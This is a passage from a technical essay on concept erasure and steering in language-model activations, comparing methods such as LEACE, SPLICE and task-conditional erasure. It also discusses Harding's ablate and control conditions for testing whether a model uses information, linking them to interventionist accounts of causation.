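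When $Z$ is +1, the second entry averages $0.9 \times 0.2 - 0.1 \times 1.8 = 0$, and its average is also zero when $Z$ is −1. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy loss can now do no better than assign each value of $Z$ a probability of one half. But the edit also reduces the second entry's correlation with $Y$ from 1 to 0.6.

Yet the sign of the second entry matches $Y$ in every row, so the sign alone gives $Y$ exactly and predicts $Z$ with 90% accuracy. The trained probe doesn't find this rule because the rule would produce a large loss on the rare inputs at 1.8 and −1.8, where it is wrong and a linear score is furthest from zero. A non-linear probe can recover $Z$ on every input by also using the size of the entry, which shows whether $Y$ and $Z$ agree. The edited vector therefore carries complete information about $Z$ even though its covariance with $Z$ is zero.

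### Complete erasure against exact preservation

The loss of correlation with $Y$ was not the fault of a clumsy edit. Let $h'$ be the edited vector, and suppose that some linear readout of it, $w \cdot h' + b$, equals $Y$ on every input. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z) = \mathrm{Cov}(w\cdot h' + b,\; Z) = w\cdot \mathrm{Cov}(h',Z)$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(h',Z)$ is the list of covariances between each entry of $h'$ and $Z$. If the left side is not zero, this list cannot be all zeros, so the edited vector still covaries with $Z$. Nothing in the proof depends on how the edit works, and it therefore covers non-linear edits too.

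How much of $Y$ an edit must remove along with $Z$ depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two properties. If both are standardised to mean zero and variance one, $Y$ is the sum of $\rho Z$ and a remainder that is uncorrelated with $Z$ and has variance $1-\rho^2$. A readout that doesn't covary with $Z$ can correlate with $Y$ only through the remainder, so its correlation with $Y$ is at most $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. For $\rho = 0.3$ this limit is 0.95, so the loss can be small. For $\rho = 0.8$ it is 0.6, as in the example, and for $\rho = 0.95$ it is 0.31.

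A similar conflict holds for information in general. If some decoder can recover $Y$ from the edited vector, the vector carries at least as much information about $Z$ as $Y$ does, which is 0.53 bits in the example. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that if the original vector $h$ takes finitely many values, each belonging to one value of $Z$, an edited vector with no information about $Z$ can keep at most $H(h \mid Z)$ bits of information about $h$.

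In the example, that is 0.47 of the original 1.47 bits, and those bits carry no information about $Y$. Apart from a constant, the only function of $(Z, Y)$ that is independent of $Z$ is whether the two agree. Knowing whether they agree leaves the chance that $Y$ is +1 at one half. So removing the covariance left $Y$ fully recoverable, but using any fixed function of the vector to remove all the information about $Z$ also removes all the information about $Y$.

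All of this concerns complete removal, and Harding replies that a test of use needs only a partial one.

### The smallest edit that removes the covariance

An early erasure method, iterative null-space projection, trains a linear probe for $Z$, projects out the probe's row space, and repeats with a new probe on the result until no probe succeeds. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) showed that when $Y$ and $Z$ are correlated, the probe for $Z$ may put weight on features that belong to $Y$, and the projection then damages those features. In the worst case, the probe relies only on the features of $Y$, so the first step removes them and leaves those of $Z$ untouched.

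In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) replaced the repeated training with a formula. They first proved that no linear probe can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every entry of the vector has zero covariance with the property. For a property with separate labels, this means every label has the same average vector. Equal averages are enough to prevent a better guess because, with a convex loss, a linear probe's average loss is never lower than it would be if each vector were replaced by the average for its label. If those averages are all the same, the probe would make one constant guess.

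Many edits meet this condition, including the one that replaces every vector with zero. *LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance between the old vector and the new. For a property with two values, write $c = \mathrm{Cov}(h,Z)$, and let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the average and the covariance matrix of the activation vectors. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, the edit is

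$$h \mapsto h - \frac{\hat z}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat z)}\,c, \qquad \hat z = c^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

The number $\hat z$ is the best linear guess of $Z$ from the vector, minus its average. The edit subtracts from each entry the part that is linearly predictable from $\hat z$. When $h = (Z, Y)$, the best guess is $Z$ itself and $c = (1, 0.8)$, so the edit subtracts $(Z, 0.8Z)$ and gives $(0,\; Y - 0.8Z)$ as before.

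The average squared change here is 1.64. Using an orthogonal projection to remove each vector's component along $c$ would also remove the covariance, but the average squared change would be 1.78. LEACE is usually an oblique projection, because the requirement determines only which direction the edit must remove, not where the vectors end up. According to *MidSteer* (2026), the plain projection that removes a steering direction is the same as LEACE when the vectors' entries have mean zero, equal variance and no correlation with one another. Activation vectors rarely meet these conditions without preprocessing.

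For a property with $k$ labels, LEACE removes at most $k - 1$ dimensions, a small part of a typical residual stream. But the number depends on how many directions covary with the property, even weakly. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the target is itself a vector and covaries with every direction of the vector being edited. Exact LEACE then deletes the entire edited vector, even though the covariance is small.

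### Protecting a second property

LEACE keeps the edit small without any reference to $Y$, and a small edit can fall on exactly the part of the vector that matters. SPLICE, which later papers call SPLINCE, adds a second requirement. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, look for the smallest linear edit $P$ that satisfies both

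$$P\,\mathrm{Cov}(h,Z) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P\,\mathrm{Cov}(h,Y) = \mathrm{Cov}(h,Y)$$

For two properties with two values each, such an edit exists unless the two covariance vectors point along the same line.

This is consistent with the proof above, because an edit can preserve a vector's covariance with a property without preserving how accurately the property can be read from the vector. In the example, SPLICE produces the vector $(0.8,\, 1)$ multiplied by $(Y - 0.8Z)/0.36$. It magnifies what LEACE left in the second entry by a factor of about 2.8, which restores the entry's covariance with $Y$ to its original value of 1. But it magnifies the unwanted variation equally, so the entry's correlation with $Y$ stays at 0.6.

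Holsteg and colleagues prove that if two projections remove the same directions, a linear classifier retrained without regularisation makes identical predictions after either one. The choice between LEACE and SPLICE matters when the classifier is regularised or when the part of the model that reads the vector stays fixed. Experiments on language models usually keep the later layers fixed, and those layers were trained with $Y$ at its original scale. However, SPLICE prioritises preserving the covariance over keeping the edit small, and Holsteg and colleagues report that it sometimes fails in middle layers.

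Another approach is to erase only some of the information that predicts $Z$. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, consider a hospital that shares vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but doesn't want to reveal which patients have a chest tube. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the rest, so the diagnosis alone gives considerable information about whether a patient has a tube. The hospital can reasonably hide only what the vector reveals about the tube beyond what the diagnosis already does.

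LEACE does badly by this standard. Among the inputs in the four-case example where $Y$ is +1, the edited entry is 0.2 if $Z$ is +1 and 1.8 if $Z$ is −1, so a reader who knows $Y$ can tell $Z$ from a simple threshold. He and colleagues prove that when $Y$ and $Z$ are correlated, an edit that removes all covariance with $Z$ either loses the linear signal for $Y$ or leaves some covariance with $Z$ among inputs that have the same $Y$. SPLICE is designed to keep the signal for $Y$, so it always leaves some of this covariance.

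Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, is the smallest edit that removes the covariance with $Z$ separately among the inputs with each value of $Y$. On $(Z, Y)$ it gives $(0.8Y,\; Y)$, from which nobody can learn more about $Z$ than $Y$ already reveals. On the X-rays it recovered most of the accuracy that LEACE had cost linear classifiers for the diagnosis. The four edits compare as follows on the example:

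| Edit | Edited vector | Average squared change | Best linear correlation with $Y$ | Covariance with $Z$ remains | Reveals $Z$ to someone who knows $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing the first entry | $(0,\; Y)$ | 1.00 | 1 | Yes | No |
| LEACE | $(0,\; Y-0.8Z)$ | 1.64 | 0.6 | No | Yes |
| SPLICE | $(2.22,\; 2.78)\times(Y-0.8Z)$ | 4.56 | 0.6 | No | Yes |
| Task-conditional LEACE | $(0.8Y,\; Y)$ | 0.36 | 1 | Yes | No |

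For an experiment on whether a model uses $Z$, the last column matters at least as much as the one before it. If the model's output changes after LEACE, the cause may be the damaged reading of $Y$. That is a much less likely cause if the output changes after the task-conditional edit. But if the output doesn't change after that edit, the model may be getting what it needs of $Z$ from $Y$.

Other recent methods also target non-linear probes. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, train a series of small networks to edit the vector. They measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which adds up squared covariances between smooth non-linear functions of two variables. With a suitable family of functions, the total is zero only if the variables are independent. Each network lowers the total between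 the edited vector and $Z$ while keeping the totals with $Y$ and with the original vector high. The steps are gradual, so the researchers can track how much information about $Y$ is lost with each further reduction in dependence on $Z$. They can't avoid this loss, and in the four-case example no deterministic network could make the vector fully independent of $Z$ and keep any information about $Y$.

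Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) use no labels for $Y$ in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They train an encoder to produce a vector independent of $Z$, and a decoder to rebuild the original vector from the encoder's output and the value of $Z$. They prove that if the decoder rebuilds the original perfectly, the encoder has kept everything about it that is independent of $Z$. The decoder can also steer the original vector by rebuilding it with a different value of $Z$.

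Under their guarantee, an edit to $Z$ can still change $Y$. For the pair $(Z, Y)$, the part independent of $Z$ is whether the two agree, and a perfect encoder would keep only that. Rebuilding the vector with the opposite value of $Z$ would then flip $Y$ on every input, because the method holds their agreement fixed. Simai and colleagues do point out that erasure and preservation cannot both be perfect when the information to be preserved is correlated with $Z$.

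### Where the linear picture stops

A reading of $Y$ at the edited layer can stay fixed while the rest of the model responds as if $Y$ had changed. Normalisation alone can cause this, because most current transformers rescale the residual-stream vector to a standard size before each layer uses it. Strengthening $Z$ therefore makes everything else in the rescaled vector weaker. In the first example, the readout $w = (0, 1)$ was perpendicular to the edit and gave 1.0 throughout. If the next layer first divides the vector by its length, the same readout gives 0.45 for $(2, 1)$, 1.0 after the projection and 0.20 after adding $3u$.

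For a very small edit to a smooth function $f$ of the vector, the steering formula survives in a modified form:

$$f(h+\alpha v) - f(h) \approx \alpha\,\nabla f(h)\cdot v$$

The gradient $\nabla f(h)$ replaces the readout $w$. Unlike $w$, it varies across inputs, so the same edit can leave $Y$ unchanged on one sentence and change it on another. For larger edits, the approximation fails because the gradient changes as $h$ moves.

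Even without a non-linear layer, the effect of one steering vector can vary between inputs. Gao and colleagues treat the difference between an input's vector and one that expresses the target property as a sum of overlapping property directions. Two steering vectors can make the same angle with this difference and still have different effects, because the parts of them that don't lie along it mix the other properties differently. We can't tell from the difference vector alone which mixtures will help and which will interfere. Braun likewise concludes that steering is unreliable for behaviours that a single direction approximates poorly.

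The size of an edit can also reverse its effect. Suppose a model is choosing among three tokens with scores 0, 0 and −4, and steering with strength $\alpha$ adds 0, $\alpha$ and $2\alpha$ to them. The score of the second token rises steadily, but its probability depends on the third token's score as well:

| Strength $\alpha$ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the second token | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

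A researcher who tried only $\alpha = 4$ would conclude that the edit had no effect on this token.

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) studied a simplified model where a linear map turns each context's vector into token scores. They proved that as the steering strength $\alpha$ grows, the probability of nearly every token rises to a single peak and then falls. The exceptions are the tokens that the steering vector favours most, which keep rising, and those it favours least, which keep falling. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak at lower strengths than most tokens that belong to it. Experiments on eleven language models supported the theory. The strength at which a token peaks depends on the context, so the same increase in strength can make a token more likely after one prompt and less likely after another.

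## The requirement to leave everything else unchanged

A developer who only wants a model to be more polite may not mind if the edit also makes its answers slightly longer. Such side effects matter much more to a researcher who wants to infer from the changed output which information the model was using. Harding's control condition addresses this problem.

### The argument

Harding's reasoning has five steps:

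1. To say that a model uses the information its vectors carry about a property $Z$ is to say that its output would get worse if a vector carried less of that information and were otherwise the same.
2. A researcher can test this by editing the vector to reduce the information about $Z$ and checking whether the output degrades.
3. The same vector carries information about another property, $Y$, so an edit meant for $Z$ can change the information about $Y$ too.
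4. If the model needs $Y$ for the task, the change to $Y$ could degrade the output by itself.
5. The degradation therefore supports the claim about $Z$ only if the edit left the information about $Y$ alone.

The conclusion is a little too strong, because a researcher who knows that an edit changed $Y$ can still try to measure how much of the degradation is due to $Y$. Feng and colleagues did this by repeating their neuron edit while protecting the refusal direction. But if nobody has protected $Y$ or measured its contribution, the result fits both explanations.

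The argument helps avoid only one mistake, concluding that a model uses $Z$ when it doesn't. When the output fails to degrade, researchers can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that the model doesn't use $Z$ when it does. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same time. The house would still have burned if only one of them had happened. Likewise, a model may have two ways of getting a verb right, and removing the information behind one of them may have no visible effect.

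### An agreement experiment that goes wrong

Harding illustrates the argument with an imaginary experiment on BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. In the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us", BERT gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave", which is correct because the subject is "man". A researcher suspects that BERT does this by representing whether each noun is singular or plural, along with a dependency parse, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. Here the parse links "man" to the missing verb as its subject, and "children" to "with". Probes for both properties succeed on the same vectors.

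To test whether BERT uses number, the researcher edits the vector until the number probe becomes uncertain. If the hypothesis is right, BERT should now give "waves" and "wave" roughly equal probability, and it does. But the researcher hasn't noticed that the edit also makes the parse probe produce a nonsensical parse. This undermines the claim about number, because BERT could also split its probability between the singular and the plural verb if it still had the number of both nouns but no longer had information about which one was the subject.

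In this case the output changed exactly as the researcher had predicted, but a side effect is often easier to spot. A referee of Harding's paper described a model that continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If an edit removed the information about number, the model should use each verb about 50% of the time. Suppose it instead gives "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1% of the time. Its performance may be worse, but only the tense has changed and the verb still agrees with the subject, so the decline is not evidence that the model encodes number.

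Harding therefore requires the output to degrade in an expected way, meaning the decline must plausibly relate to $Z$ and look like uncertainty about $Z$. Other things being equal, a larger decline of this kind is stronger evidence.

Researchers can also test the edit on inputs where the property should make no difference. Apart from "was" and "were", English past-tense verbs have the same form for singular and plural subjects. An edit that removed only grammatical number should therefore barely affect the probability of "waved" after "Yesterday the man with the children". Harding suggests treating a decline on inputs like this as evidence that the edit changed something besides its target.

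Side effects are a less likely explanation when an edit improves the output. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe to predict number agreement from the activations of an LSTM, an older kind of language model. They then used the probe to adjust the activations, and the model became more accurate at agreement. Accidental damage to other properties would seldom improve accuracy, although the adjustment could have worked by correcting a related property, such as which noun is the subject.

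### The ablate and control conditions

To make the argument testable, Harding has to define what it means to reduce the information about $Z$ and preserve the information about $Y$. Both definitions depend on how the downstream part of the model decodes the vector, which nobody knows, so she uses probes as stand-ins. For each property, she considers all the successful probes that are plausible models of this decoding. She suggests, for example, that plausible probes should be linear and no larger than their accuracy requires, but she does not fully define "plausible".

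Let $a(h)$ be the edited vector. An edit satisfies the ablate condition for $Z$ if it makes every such probe for $Z$ less certain:

$$H\big(g_Z(a(h))\big) > H\big(g_Z(h)\big)$$

Suppose a probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.95, which is an entropy of 0.29 bits. An edit that lowers the probability to 0.8 raises the entropy to 0.72 bits and satisfies the condition for this probe. An edit that makes the probe give "plural" a probability of 0.95 fails the condition, because the probe is as certain as before. For edits that replace one value with another, Harding has a separate condition, which requires the probes' predictions to move towards a chosen target.

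An edit satisfies the control condition for $Y$ if it barely changes the prediction of any plausible, successful probe for $Y$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(a(h))\big) \approx 0$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much one set of probabilities, $p$, differs from another, $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p_y \log_2 \frac{p_y}{q_y}$$

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If a probe for tense assigns "past" a probability of 0.9 before the edit and 0.85 afterward, the divergence is about 0.016 bits. If the probability falls to 0.5, the divergence is 0.53 bits.

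Harding counts a model as using the information about $Z$ on a given input if the output degrades in an expected way after an edit that satisfies the ablate condition for $Z$ and the control condition for all other properties.

Both conditions apply to every plausible probe, for different reasons. If a researcher overlooks a plausible probe for $Z$, the edit may miss the information the model uses, and the output may not change even though the model uses $Z$. If the researcher overlooks one for $Y$, the edit may damage $Y$ without the researcher noticing, as in the BERT example.

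Whether an edit passes can depend on how accurate a probe must be to count as successful. In the earlier example of the vector $(Z, Y)$, the two properties agree on 90% of inputs. Shrinking the entry for $Z$ makes the predictions of a probe that reads this entry less certain, and doesn't affect a probe that reads $Y$ from the other entry. But a third probe could predict $Z$ from the entry for $Y$ and be right 90% of the time. If that accuracy counts as success, the edit fails the ablate condition, because this probe's predictions are as certain as before. Making them less certain would require shrinking the entry for $Y$.

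Yetman describes the control condition as a check on whether a probe trained to predict $Y$ can still do so after the edit, which is a weaker requirement than Harding's. A probe that assigns the right label a probability of 0.95 before the edit and 0.6 afterward is still correct, but the divergence between the two predictions is 0.48 bits. Later layers may respond to the strength of a signal as well as its sign, so the edit could affect the output through $Y$ even if the probe's accuracy stays the same.

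### An edit that protects chosen properties

Harding also proposes a way to build the control condition into the edit. She starts from gradient-based edits, which move a vector in small steps until a probe gives the desired prediction:

$$h_{k+1} = h_k - \eta\,\nabla L(h_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the original vector, $\eta$ sets the size of each step, and $L$ is a loss that falls as the probe's prediction approaches its target. Harding adds a penalty for each property that the researcher wants to protect:

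$$L(h_k) = \mathrm{CE}\big(q_Z,\; g_Z(h_k)\big) + \sum_{Y} \lambda_Y\, \mathrm{CE}\big(g_Y(h_0),\; g_Y(h_k)\big)$$

$\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy, $q_Z$ is the target prediction for $Z$, and $\lambda_Y$ is the weight on protecting $Y$. To reduce the information about $Z$, the researcher can choose a target that gives every label the same probability.

The penalty matches the control condition because the cross-entropy between the original and new predictions equals the entropy of the original prediction, $g_Y(h_0)$, plus the divergence between the two. That entropy is fixed, so lowering the penalty means lowering the divergence. The penalty has no effect at the first step, because the divergence starts at its minimum of zero. Once that step has changed the prediction for $Y$, the penalty pushes the prediction back towards its original value.

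In the earlier example with the vector $(2, 1)$ and the readout $(0.6, 0.8)$ for $Y$, gradient steps without a penalty lead to $(0, 1)$, as the projection does. With a penalty and small enough steps, they lead to $(0, 2.5)$, so the gradient method produces the oblique edit by itself. Any positive penalty weight gives the same result, because a single vector satisfies both conditions. If the two probes' row spaces shared a direction, there might be no such vector, and the weight would determine the compromise.

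The penalty protects only the probes included in the sum, and a gradient method may exploit their weaknesses. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) made gradient-based edits with algorithms from research on adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input to fool a classifier. Such an edit might change a probe's prediction without affecting what the later layers decode. Canby and colleagues therefore checked the results with validation probes that had not guided the edits and were trained on different sentences.

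### The endless list of other properties

Nobody can train a probe for every property other than $Z$. No edit could satisfy the control condition for all of these properties anyway, because some are defined partly in terms of $Z$. For example, when $Z$ is number, an edit that makes a past-tense sentence's vector less informative about number also makes it less informative about whether the sentence has both a plural subject and a past-tense verb.

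Harding replies that researchers need to control only for properties that appear in some plausible explanation of the model's behaviour. When studying BERT's choice of verb, they need to control for the parse, which is a rival explanation, but not for the combination of number and tense. Language models and experts on the task can suggest candidates. A model may also rely on properties that don't match any familiar human concept. To find these, researchers can study the geometry of the activation vectors or search automatically for what the inputs that activate a particular neuron have in common.

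A long list of properties is practical because the researcher can train every probe on the same stored vectors without running the language model again. Harding sees no problem with including redundant properties, and there is none if the edit would leave them unchanged anyway. But protecting a property that the edit would otherwise change can make the edit larger. In the example above, the unprotected edit moves the vector a distance of 2, while the edit that preserves $Y$ moves it 2.5. The extra movement could disturb a property that isn't on the list.

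To protect properties that nobody has thought of, Harding recommends the smallest edit that makes the intended change. This is a sensible precaution when nothing else is known, but a small edit can still do damage, as with LEACE.

Researchers sometimes check only a small part of this requirement. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses a steering report that describes a substantial effect on chosen questions but includes no broad measurement of other effects. It also describes a study outside language models that explicitly tested what steering preserves. The researchers steered a model's vectors for abnormal clinical recordings towards those for normal ones. They had already trained probes for the target property and for other properties, and they used these probes, unchanged, to measure the results as they strengthened the edit.

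### Edits that disturb everything a little

Harding accepts that any change to a vector shared by many properties is likely to have some effect on properties other than the target, so the control condition requires only that those properties be approximately preserved. She adds that the ablate condition is easy to meet, because any increase in the entropy of the probes' predictions is enough. Iterative null-space projection removes much more information than a test of use requires. The proof that complete erasure harms correlated properties therefore doesn't rule out a useful partial edit.

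However, a smaller edit isn't necessarily more selective. Halving an edit halves its effect on every linear readout, so the change in $Y$ stays just as large relative to the change in $Z$. For small edits, the effects on the output also shrink roughly in proportion. If 40% of the degradation came through $Y$ before the halving, about 40% of the smaller degradation will still come through $Y$.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence can hide this problem because, for small changes, it shrinks with the square of the change. Suppose an edit moves a probe's probability for "past" from 0.9 to 0.8. The divergence is 0.053 bits. If a weaker edit moves the probability only to 0.89, the change is ten times smaller, but the divergence is about seventy times smaller, at 0.0008 bits. A researcher can therefore bring the divergence arbitrarily close to zero by weakening the edit, without making the experiment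 better at telling $Z$ and $Y$ apart. The control condition is informative only if the researcher compares the change in $Y$ with the change in $Z$.

Canby and colleagues use a measure that shrinks in proportion to the change. Their selectivity score compares a validation probe's prediction for a protected property before the edit, $p$, with its prediction afterward, $q$:

$$\mathrm{Sel} = 1 - \frac{d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p,q)}{m(p)}, \qquad d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |p_y - q_y|$$

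The number $m(p)$ is the largest possible distance from the original prediction, so the score runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means the prediction didn't change. Moving "past" from 0.9 to 0.8 gives a selectivity of 0.89, and moving it only to 0.89 gives 0.99.

An edit that does nothing would have perfect selectivity, so Canby and colleagues also measure completeness, which is how fully the edit changed its target. They combine the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same selectivity formula and the same harmonic mean to score edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M.

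Researchers can also judge the size of a side effect by comparing it with the effect of random edits. Harding cites Elazar and colleagues, who compared a projection aimed at one property with a projection that removed the same number of random dimensions. If the targeted edit changes the probes for $Y$ no more than random edits of equal size do, it has no special effect on $Y$.

Leaving everything else unchanged is a demanding standard. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a dot product of about 1/64 with any given direction, so random edits have little effect on a particular linear readout. A targeted edit can therefore easily degrade the output more than random edits do. That result makes general damage an unlikely explanation, but it would be just as likely whether the edit worked through $Z$ or through an overlapping direction for $Y$.

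Harding also suggests that if the predictions for two properties tend to change together under many random edits, the vector's information about them is probably linked.

Researchers can also choose inputs for which the rival explanations predict different results. For the BERT experiment, they could use "The man with the child ___ at us", where both nouns are singular. A damaged parse should make little difference here, because either noun takes "waves". If the edit removed the information about number, "waves" and "wave" should still become about equally likely.

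This strategy works only if suitable inputs exist, so it cannot separate "poodle" from "dog". A result from specially chosen sentences may also not hold for ordinary text, where the model might rely on different information. When researchers cannot separate two properties at all, Harding allows that it may be indeterminate which of them the vectors represent.

### Probes that misread the vector

Both conditions depend on probes, and a probe may decode a vector differently from how the model does. Harding proposes training several successful probes for each property and requiring an edit to satisfy the conditions for all of them. She treats these probes as a sample of all plausible ones.

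She also mentions a method by Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, who train probes while setting random entries of the vector to zero. If a vector encodes the same property in several places, an ordinary probe may depend on only one of them. A probe trained with missing entries is more likely to use them all.

Even with these precautions, if all the probes are linear, they can miss a change to information that the model decodes non-linearly. More powerful edits and probes reduce this risk, but Davies and Khakzar point out that a more powerful edit may cause more collateral damage, which makes a change in behaviour harder to attribute to the target.

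A probe can also wrongly indicate that an edit changed a protected property. If $Y$ and $Z$ are correlated in the training data, a probe for $Y$ may partly rely on information about $Z$. Its prediction will then change when $Z$ is edited, even if the edit leaves $Y$ unchanged. Canby and colleagues tried to avoid this in an experiment on sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The target was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and the protected property was the number of the other noun, "keys". They selected the validation probes' training sentences so that the two were independent. In BERT's final layer, these probes predicted the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy and the other noun's number with 88.4%.

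Even a good probe may be unreliable on edited vectors, because it was trained only on unedited ones. Canby and colleagues note that no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number, so no natural vector shows what a successful removal should look like. They suggest this may be why methods that removed a property had lower completeness scores than methods that replaced one value with another. A low score can therefore mean either that the edit failed or that the probe was inaccurate on the edited vector.

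Interchange interventions use a natural vector as the replacement, but Harding points out that they avoid the problem only under two assumptions. If two sentences differ only in number, then for the replacement to change only number, the model must represent number correctly in the replacement sentence and represent every other property the same way in both sentences. Choosing such sentences doesn't guarantee either condition, because models sometimes respond differently to inputs that look equivalent to people. Explaining such failures is one reason to study representations.

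Editing an early layer adds a further complication because many layers follow before the output. Those later layers may compensate for the edit or respond strangely to an unusual vector. Harding suggests checking the effect layer by layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion from vectors to token probabilities at earlier layers. This can show where the model's prediction begins to change.

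### Woodward's conditions on an intervention

The requirement to leave other things unchanged is much older than language models. In interventionist theories of causation, $Z$ causes an outcome if the right kind of intervention on $Z$ would change that outcome. James Woodward, in *Causation and Manipulability*, gives four conditions that an intervention must meet. The table applies them to an edit aimed at $Z$, with the model's output as the outcome:

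| Condition on the intervention | Applied to an edit |
|---|---|
| It alone determines the value of its target. | The edit fully determines what the vector indicates about $Z$. |
| It has no direct effect on the outcome that bypasses the target. | The edit affects the output only through $Z$. |
| Nothing that causes the intervention affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the target. | Whatever led the researcher to make the edit has no separate effect on the output. |
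| It leaves the outcome's other causes unchanged, apart from those through which the target acts. | The edit leaves $Y$ alone if the model also uses $Y$. |

The condition on what causes the intervention is usually easy to meet, because a researcher can run the model twice on the same input, once with the edit and once without. The condition that the intervention alone determines its target is harder to meet. Steering adds to the vector's existing information about $Z$, and a partial reduction leaves some of that information in place. Philosophers call such interventions soft. Soft interventions are a limited problem for a test of use, since a partial change to $Z$ can still show whether $Z$ affects the output.

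The remaining two conditions may fail when properties are entangled. The edit in the BERT example affects the choice of verb through both the parse and number. A drug trial without a placebo has a similar flaw, since patients may improve because they expect the treatment to work, not because of the drug.

Woodward's exemption for causes through which the target acts implies that the control condition applies to the edited vector, not to everything the model computes from it. If the model uses the subject's number to work out the verb's number in a later layer, editing the subject's number should change what that layer carries about the verb. Keeping the verb's number fixed in that layer would block the effect the researcher wants to observe.

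An intervention that changes several variables at once is called fat-handed. In *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions*, Markus Eronen (2020) argues that most interventions on psychological causes are both fat-handed and soft. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether negative thoughts cause anxiety. A treatment meant to reduce negative thinking may also change other mental states that affect anxiety, and psychologists often cannot measure exactly what it changed.

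Some fat-handedness is unavoidable because variables can depend on each other in ways that aren't causal. In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter discuss *Mimosa*, a plant whose leaves fold when touched. The folding consists of a release of potassium ions, a drop in pressure inside certain cells and the collapse of their tissue. Nobody could change the folding while holding all of these fixed. The standard interventionist definition of a direct cause requires holding every other variable in the set fixed, which is impossible when the set includes both the folding and its parts.

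Changing the information a vector carries about $Z$ requires changing some of its numbers, so the requirement to leave "everything else" unchanged has to refer to other properties, not the vector's other entries. Even among properties, some dependencies are not causal, as when being a poodle entails being a dog.

Baumgartner and Gebharter use this difficulty as evidence. If scientists can change a whole by intervening on a part and change the part by intervening on the whole, and every intervention on the whole is fat-handed, the best explanation may be that the part helps to constitute the whole. Similarly, if researchers tried many kinds of edit and every one that changed $Z$ also changed $Y$, this would be some evidence of a dependence between the two that no better edit could remove.

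Woodward also distinguishes between two ideas of intervention. In the first, an intervention sets a variable to a value, with no restriction on when this is possible. The second requires the intervention to be possible in some sense, for example by having a coherent description. A researcher can set the numbers in a vector to any values. But an input about a poodle that is not a dog has no coherent description, so an edit to the vector can be possible even when the corresponding change in content is not.

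### The same difficulty in other sciences

Yetman accepts that one vehicle can have several contents but argues that this poses no special threat to research on language models. All sciences that study causes through interventions have to develop controls for overlapping causes. One of Yetman's examples is transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which neuroscientists use a magnetic coil near the scalp to alter activity in part of the brain. They too disagree about how to interpret the results. If overlapping causes made interventions worthless in principle, much accepted science would also be worthless.

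This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses all editing experiments, but it does not make any particular experiment reliable. Other sciences deal with the problem case by case. Medical researchers give some patients a placebo, and neuroscientists use sham stimulation, which reproduces the sound of the coil without its usual effect on the brain. Those controls do not support an editing experiment that never checks $Y$.

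Eronen starts from the same theory of causation and concludes that the search for psychological causes faces major obstacles, partly because it is unclear how much anyone can infer from fat-handed interventions. On this view, the difficulty that language-model research shares with psychology is a reason for concern about both fields.

Unlike psychologists, researchers who study language models can run a model again on exactly the same input, record every number in the vector, and train new probes on the stored vectors when someone suggests another explanation. This makes it much easier to find out what an edit changed, but researchers still can't be sure that the probes decode the vectors as the model does, and they can't separate properties that are linked by definition.

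Yetman adds that if a probe can no longer predict $Y$ after an edit to $Z$, this suggests that the information about the two cannot be separated because it has the same vehicle. But one failed edit is weak evidence of this. In the example with the vector $(2, 1)$, a researcher who tried only the projection would have concluded that the two readings were inseparable, although the oblique edit separates them.

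## Other definitions of "otherwise unchanged"

Harding's control condition compares probes' predictions before and after an edit. Researchers also define "otherwise unchanged" in terms of the vector itself, the model's answers, or the facts that an edit implies, and the same edit can meet one definition and fail another. Suppose a researcher edits a model's activation vector for Paris so that the model places the city in Japan. Whether the city's continent, language and time zone should stay the same depends on the definition.

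"Otherwise unchanged" is ambiguous in ordinary English. The philosopher Nelson Goodman discussed a similar case: if New York City were in Georgia, it would be in the South, but if Georgia included New York City, then Georgia would not be entirely in the South. Likewise, a Japanese Paris could be a city that has moved to East Asia, which would change its continent, or a European city under Japanese rule, which would not. A city can be on a different continent from most of its country, as Cayenne is in South America but belongs to France.

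### The smallest edit

One definition ignores what the numbers mean and asks only that they change as little as possible. Among all the vectors that give the target value, the researcher picks the one closest to the original:

$$h' = \arg\min_{x}\ \|x-h\| \quad\text{such that}\quad g_Z(x) = \text{Japan}$$

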